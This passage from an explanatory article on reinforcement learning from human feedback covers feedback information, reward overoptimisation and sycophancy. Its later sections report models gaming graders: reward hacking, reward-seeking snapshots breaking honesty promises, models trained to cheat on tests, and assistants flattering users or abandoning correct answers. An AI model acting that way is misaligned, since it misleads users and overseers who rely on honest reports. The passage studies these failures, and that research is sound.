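which is 0.36 bit. The table gives the result for other rates of agreement, along with the accuracy of a majority vote among three labellers.

| Two labellers agree | Each is right | Information per comparison | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 bit | 81% |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bit | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 bit | 96% |
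| 90% | 95% | 0.70 bit | 99% |

Real comparisons break the assumptions in ways that can make the estimate too low or too high. It can be too low because some pairs are easier than others. In an extreme case, labellers might always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time overall, but the average comparison would carry 0.46 bit, provided the training process could tell which pairs were which. Shared mistakes can make the estimate too high. If most labellers prefer the more confident answer, they will agree with each other even when they are wrong, and a majority vote won't correct the error. The equation also has a second solution, p = 0.16, because labellers who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as labellers who are right 84% of the time.

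A reward model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, because it can average over many noisy comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on how often any model could predict their choices, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. This limit is probably too low, because a model that always picked the better report would match an expert whenever the expert was right, which is 83% of the time under the assumptions above. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if the experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on all the others. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another, so by this reasoning it was roughly as accurate as a single labeller. It predicted the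 choices of labellers whose judgements it had not trained on 69.6% of the time.

The total amount of human information in such a project is small. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. The 36 pairs it produces overlap heavily, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Even if InstructGPT's labellers had ranked nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts without a mistake or tie, they would have supplied about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

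More labels can't always make up for poor ones. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those where the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. People split about evenly in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in quality. Xing adds an attention factor to that model, so the log-odds of choosing one answer equal attention × true difference, plus any default preference for one of them. With no default preference, people facing a true difference of 2 choose the better answer 88% of the time at full attention, but only 55% of the time when attention is 0.1. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to learn which answer is better grows as 1/attention², so halving the attention quadruples the number of labels.

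Uneven attention can put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose that A is the best of three answers and C the worst. A's advantages are subtle, so 60% of people choose A over B and 60% choose it over C. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 88% choose B. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A because B beats C by a wide margin. Xing shows that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix this. Paying for more careful judgements or asking people to look for specific flaws might.

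### One score for a whole answer

Even a reward model that has learned people's preferences well gives the policy only one score for an answer that may contain hundreds of tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes writing as a series of decisions in which each token is an action. Every action gets a reward of zero except the token that ends the answer, which gets the entire score.

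With no separate estimate for each token, the policy-gradient update from one answer of T tokens is

(score − baseline) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where g₁ is the change to the network's weights that would make the first token more probable, and so on. As *ARCA* (2026) points out, this spreads a single number evenly over all the tokens. If an answer about South Africa scores well because it names the right president, training also reinforces the greeting and the choice of "however" over "but".

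These accidental effects cancel out over many answers, but slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many answers. Suppose the policy writes 64 answers to a question and half succeed. Half of the answers contain "but" and half "however", and the choice makes no difference to success. By luck alone, the success rates of the two groups will typically differ by about 12 percentage points, and training will favour the word with the higher rate. With 200 such irrelevant choices, at least one will almost certainly appear to change the success rate by 30 points or more. A phrase that really did raise success by 10 points would be hard to distinguish from them.

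Longer answers make this worse. If one token determines the score and every token contributes a change of similar size, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Training on 200-token answers then takes about 200 times as many samples as it would if the update used only the token that mattered. PPO's value network is meant to help identify which tokens mattered, but ordinary GRPO has no component that does this.

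Another difficulty is that a pass-or-fail reward provides little information when success is rare. It carries a full bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, each answer carries 0.08 bit on average, and a group of 64 answers has a 53% chance of containing no success at all. Every answer in such a group has an advantage of zero, so GRPO learns nothing from it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that, in a simplified setting, the number of answers needed to estimate the gradient reliably grows in inverse proportion to the success rate. The problem mainly affects training on automatic checks, such as unit tests, because a reward model trained on comparisons can usually give a bad answer a higher score than a terrible one.

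### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can only help in this way if its scores differ enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt. Reward variance is separate from accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

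Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 2, but the advantages are 100 times smaller, so the policy moves much more slowly. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would solve this simple case, but it wouldn't help if the reward model gave −1 to gibberish and between 0.98 and 1 to every sensible answer. Most of the model's range would then cover answers that the policy never writes, and the scores of the answers it does write would stay close together.

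Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. They also proved that learning can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, provided the inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than all the others. The second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and both proofs assume exact gradients.

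Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and took an existing reward model's scores as the true scores, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data, then made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was therefore 100% accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11. The other five were only 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true score significantly more slowly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect models even worked better than training with the true scores, whose variance was 0.26. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in the true score, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation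 of 0.94.

The result applies to short training. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with the imperfect reward models, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy also matters more for best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores affects which answer it keeps. GRPO avoids part of the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, but this magnifies the reward model's random errors as much as the real differences.

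This makes Xing's hidden differences a bigger problem. If labellers can't spot a subtle error in one of two fluent answers, their choices split evenly, the reward model learns nearly equal scores for both, and training does almost nothing to discourage the error.

### Scoring steps and tokens

An obvious remedy is to score the parts of an answer separately. In DeepSeek's mathematics experiments, GRPO worked better with a score for each step of a solution than with a single score at the end. But someone or something has to judge each part, which is easier for a proof than for a letter of condolence.

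*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) proposes dividing the existing score instead. The method uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing a team's winnings according to each member's contribution. Suppose an answer consists of a correct name and a note that the information may be out of date. The reward model gives 0 to an empty answer, 2 to the name alone, 0 to the note alone and 3 to both. The name adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5. The note adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. The shares always add up to the original score.

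Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of an answer's parts. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so longer answers need approximations. Zhang criticises earlier methods for using reward models to score unfinished answers, which differ from the complete answers the models were trained on. Shapley values also depend on scores for incomplete combinations, so this objection may still partly apply. Dividing a score among the parts can make the gradient less noisy, but it adds no information about what people want.

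### Written critiques

A written critique adds information because it can point to the mistake and suggest a correction. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, a 50-token critique supplies about 150 bits, though some of those only reflect the critic's choice of words. Song and colleagues tested two ways of training a model on critiques to improve its first attempt, when no critique is available.

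In self-distillation, the model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes the second answer more probable as a response to the original question alone, in proportion to how much its reward exceeds the average reward of the first attempts. This baseline matters because if the critiques are so good that every second answer is correct, comparing second answers with each other gives an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from its successful corrections. The other method, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict the text of the critique.

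Both methods beat GRPO trained with only a final score. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed on its first attempt at four of the tasks.

| | Before training | GRPO, score only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
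| LitBench (stories, marked out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Simply adding the critique to the conversation and rewarding both attempts usually did little to improve the first attempt. Accuracy with this method was 35.2% on Knights and Knaves, although on another puzzle, Binary Matrix, it rose from 12.5% to 95.0%. Self-distillation did clearly worse when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct.

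The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the model being trained. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's ability to solve the problems, and the experiment doesn't show how well critiques from people would work. The improvement was much larger on puzzles than on competition mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

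### Learning from a better-informed copy

Distillation can supply a signal at every token. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token. Because the student learns from its own text, it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has also seen feedback, such as the correct answer or an error message from a program.

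Suppose the student gives "Jacob" a probability of 0.6 and "Cyril" 0.3 as the first word of the South African president's name. The teacher, a copy of the same model that has seen the right answer, gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The reward for each token is essentially the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so "Cyril" gets a reward of +1.1 and "Jacob" gets −2.5. Tokens on which the two copies agree get close to zero. The method therefore concentrates credit on the tokens that the feedback would change. It also gives a reward to every token in the vocabulary, including those the student didn't write.

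But a bare preference between two answers gives the copy little information. It needs something more specific, such as a critique or a correct solution. Distillation makes better use of rich feedback, but somebody still has to provide it.

### How much does a pretrained model need?

These remedies are needed only if a shortage of bits is a serious problem. The main argument against this is that a pretrained model already contains most of what it needs, so training only has to select from it. In the three-answer example from the previous section, answer C started with a probability of 20%. Making it certain took a KL divergence of 1.61, which is 2.3 bits in base-2 logarithms. Selecting an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million takes about 20 bits. By contrast, a learner that started with no preference among 50,000 tokens would need about 1,560 bits to settle on a single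 100-token answer.

Experiments with small updates support this view. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In its smallest standard form, LoRA trains about 3 million weights for Llama 3.1 8B instead of 8 billion. This was enough to match full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In supervised learning on large datasets, small sets of added weights fell behind full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity. The company had expected this difference because reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits if every attempt yields one, and 3 million weights can easily store that much.

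In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its score on school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Their explanation is that a reward supplies few bits but nearly all of them concern success, whereas a model that imitates a solution also has to learn its wording.

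The jump to 91% probably exaggerates how much reasoning 26 bytes can add. In another set of measurements by Morris and colleagues, the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same test and the 13-number version scored 91.8%. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Although the final change fits into 208 bits, finding it took far more feedback, with 90,000 scored answers from three passes through 7,500 problems and four attempts at each problem per pass.

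Both sides can be right. A few bits may be enough to describe the change a model needs, but finding that change can take a great deal of computation when each answer yields at most one noisy bit. Thinking Machines Lab has itself reported that a reward for every token, taken from a teacher model, gave a 50- to 100-fold speedup over a reward for the outcome alone.

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before learning whether it succeeded gets at most 0.0001 bit per token, and a task that takes a million tokens yields a hundredth of that per token. Ord estimates that this kind of training yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than predicting text. RLHF for ordinary chatbot answers is near the low end of this range, because a one-bit score for a 300-token answer provides about 900 times less information than the 3 bits per token from predicting text. The inefficiency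 mostly adds computing, because the reward model, once it exists, can score any number of answers without further human work. However, it can't supply more knowledge of people's preferences than it got from the comparisons and its own pretraining.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can raise them, and that some bits are worth more than others. Whether a task succeeded nearly always matters, for example, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does. Ord guesses that the shortage of information makes reinforcement learning produce deep but narrow skills. InstructGPT is some evidence against this for RLHF. Nearly all of its training prompts were in English and few involved code, yet it could answer questions about programs and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Its supervised stage may explain part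 of this, but the small amount of feedback clearly didn't limit the improvement to the tasks people had judged.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results for reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Counting the bits of feedback can't fully explain such poor returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing for the same gain, each tenfold increase would still bring the same improvement. Returns would get worse only if each unit of computing also supplied less information as training went on, which can happen when answers grow longer.

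The bit-counting argument shows that rewards are far too slow a way to learn facts about the world from scratch. LeCun concludes that most learning should be self-supervised, with the resulting knowledge used for planning. But RLHF already follows the proportions of LeCun's cake, since tuning InstructGPT took only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train GPT-3. The argument is much weaker as a case against using a little reinforcement learning at the end, where the task is to choose among things the model can already do. Counting bits also doesn't measure whether they are correct. If labellers always preferred the longer answer, they would agree perfectly and supply a full bit with every comparison, but the model would learn to write needlessly long answers.

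## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a learned reward?

Training against a reward model can make a policy worse even if the reward model scores almost every answer correctly. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. With harder optimisation, the policy produces more overrated answers. True quality then stops rising and eventually falls, while the reward model's score keeps going up. Researchers call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

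### Why average accuracy doesn't protect the policy

Suppose that a reward model correctly gives 0 to ordinary answers but wrongly gives 5 to the one answer in 10,000 that is worthless. It is right about 99.99% of the original model's answers. But the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β scales each answer's original probability in proportion to exp(reward/β), so it favours answers with higher rewards. Worthless answers make up 1.5% of its output when β = 1, 69% when β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.25.

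*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a simplified setting that uses a two-layer network and replaces text with random numbers. Lowering β concentrates the policy on better answers but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only a limited range of β works well.

The overrated answers also tend to lie outside the reward model's training data. Labellers compare answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. Their comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about common answers but rarely include an answer that the policy would write once in 10,000 tries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit,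 and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

Ordinary noise does less damage. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better. Optimisation then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments quality did fall, so they concluded that noise of this kind couldn't be the whole explanation.

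### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its score as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

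They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n. The gold score of the resulting answers rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

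Here α reflects how fast true quality rises at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The researchers fitted both constants to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. If an answer beats a fraction u of the reference model's answers, best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n selects gives

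KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83, so d is 1.35. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, where the divergence is about 6. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10, and it still predicted the gold score accurately.

### Where true quality peaks

The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the reward formulas gives the height of each peak.

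| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| True reward gained at the peak | α²/4β | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the distance at which that gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

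With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 148 answers per prompt. The whole gain would be lost at about 24 million answers per prompt. Best-of-n with a few dozen answers would therefore stay well short of the peak in this example, but reinforcement learning can pass its own peak if it runs for too long.

The KL divergences of the two methods aren't comparable, however. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence for the same improvement. This may be partly because a policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting reward, such as preferring one synonym to another. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in the gold score.

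### Bigger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the training data held constant, the fitted constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell, so with a larger reward model the policy could move further from its starting point before performance peaked, and the peak was higher.

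Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though the improvement didn't follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same data made no difference.

A larger policy didn't overoptimise more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

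Work by Gao and colleagues raises doubts about the KL penalty, which is standard practice. When they varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would have, but didn't improve its answers at a given distance. The researchers cautioned that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

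The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of networks, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, which leaves out any errors human labellers would make.

### How far the data allow a policy to move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the amount of data. They assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Leaving out a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the largest gain that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can support is roughly

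σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

The best of N random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the original model can single out roughly the best answer in exp(K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't identify anything rarer than the best of those. The data therefore don't support moving the policy to a divergence greater than about log M.

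To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, with or without noise in the labels.

Adding more data therefore helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8. That doubles the divergence the policy can usefully reach, but raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. The formula is also hard to use to decide when to stop PPO, because the experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers. In reinforcement learning, much of the divergence can come from changes that don't affect quality.

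### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods give no proxy score to track, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge how often the policy's answers beat human ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

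They also tried correcting for length, the best-known error that policies exploit. This changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policy can still exploit other flaws after one is corrected.

### When a KL penalty can't contain the errors

The reassuring result about noise holds only if very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the reward model overrates a fraction 1/t² of answers by more than t points. Large errors are then uncommon but not extremely rare, and statisticians call their distribution heavy-tailed. The table shows what happens when a policy gives a small probability to the most overrated answers and otherwise stays the same.

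| Overrated by at least | Share in the reference model | Share in the policy | KL divergence | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 | at least 10 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.13 | at least 100 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | at least 1,000 |

The score rises without limit as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and the answers need not get any better. The KL penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare an answer was before optimisation. If the errors followed a bell curve, larger errors would become rare so quickly that the penalty for making an overrated answer likely would grow with the square of its error and soon outweigh the gain.

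A real reward model gives finite scores to texts of limited length, so the extreme version can't occur. But a few absurdly high scores would still cause trouble if training found them. Capping the reward is a simple defence because it limits how much reward any single answer can get.

### Remedies

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy, and the KL penalty seems to be largely a way of doing this. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked. Developers need another measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements of the latest answers.

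Those judgements can also go into a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated what this would achieve if training covered the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then contributes (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, k rounds gain βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, the formula also implies that ten rounds could reach a peak ten times as high, but Gao and colleagues expected it to break down with too many rounds. New comparisons mainly correct the reward model in the region the policy has just entered, and they don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise. Without new comparisons, an agent in 2017 learned only half of Pong.

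Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score less when the models disagree. They use either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models all give an ordinary answer about 2, but give a strange one 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6. Both answers average about 2, but the strange one gets 0 if the developer uses the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and other pessimistic scoring among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. They also cite a proof that a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where the ordinary one fails, if the data cover the relevant answers. However, an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its models share. If all five learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all score a needlessly long answer too highly.

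Higuchi and colleagues also analyse giving high-reward examples more weight when fitting the reward model, so that it is most accurate on the kinds of outputs the policy is moving towards. Ideally, the weights come from reliable reward labels. If they come from an existing imperfect reward model, its errors distort the new one, and a narrower range of β works.

### Can training teach a model to seek reward?

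The policies in these experiments found the proxy's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. A capable model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers didn't intend. An agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting accordingly, and the resulting behaviour can look perfectly good. For example, a model may decide against faking a test result only because a grader would probably notice.

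A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so watching them in those cases won't tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If both copies follow the grader, each will write code in the style that the grader prefers in its documents.

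The method needs two opposing preferences because, in an earlier version with documents about a single party, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

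They then tested snapshots from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers generally increased during training. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

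In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The documents said that the grader rewarded either task completion or honesty, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
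| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These effects are strong, but the invented documents may have influenced the models in other ways. Both sets made the early snapshot break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was one course project on a different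 model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

### Why a trait spreads during training

Whether reward-seeking takes hold depends partly on how common it is to begin with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO, borrowed from population genetics. With each batch of training, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight in the policy grows by

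a constant × the behaviour's share of answers × its average advantage

A behaviour found in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.2 therefore initially grows four times as fast as one found in 1% of answers with an advantage of 1. The rule predicted changes in behaviour during training better than initial frequency alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It does this with a framework called trait selection decomposition, which the researchers tested on several models and training set-ups. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, even a very small initial tendency to seek reward can become dominant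 if the training is varied enough.

The rule from population genetics shows why. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which appears in 10% of answers there. Reward-seeking appears in only 1% of answers, but in every environment, and it earns the same advantage. With 10 environments, each trick gets a tenth of the training, so it grows about as fast as reward-seeking at first. With 100 environments, reward-seeking grows ten times as fast as any single trick.

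But doing what the user wants also works in many environments, so varied training should favour that too. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader rewards something other than what was intended, so the grader's accuracy matters at least as much as the variety of the training.

The selection argument applies to any source of reward, not only human feedback, and the grader in Højmark and colleagues' documents was an automatic system for scoring code. Replacing human judges with automatic checks could remove many of the errors that a model exploits, but the model could still learn to aim at passing the check.

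## What does a model learn when its judges err or disagree?

Averaging over many comparisons removes labellers' random errors but not the errors most of them share, so a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would also predict their shared mistakes. Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. In the Bradley–Terry model, this puts the flattering answer 0.85 points ahead, and collecting a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

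Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculated how much extra judges can help. In their setting, M judges compare the policy's behaviour with a fixed reference in each of K rounds. Each judge's choice probabilities may differ from an ideal judge's by a total of up to ω over all the rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case loss in performance relative to the best policy is at least the larger of √(K/M) and ω. With 10,000 rounds, going from one judge to 100 reduces √(K/M) from 100 to 10, but if ω is 50, the worst-case loss is at least 50 however many judges take part. Treating the labels as unbiased can lead to a much larger loss of about ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. These are worst cases, and biases in different directions can partly cancel.

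### What the comparisons reward

The best-studied systematic error is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. The assistants also gave more favourable feedback on writing that users said they liked or had written.

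To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression then predicted from these features which answer the labeller had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a labeller's choice, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Labellers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

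Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test whether judges favor accurate answers over ones that agree with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The 95% figure exaggerates the everyday risk, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no supporting detail.

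Agreeing with users is often correct because their claims are often valid. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to assess whether each user's claim was valid before measuring how strongly the answers agreed with it, in three public datasets. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more strongly with the user than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less strongly.

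| | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

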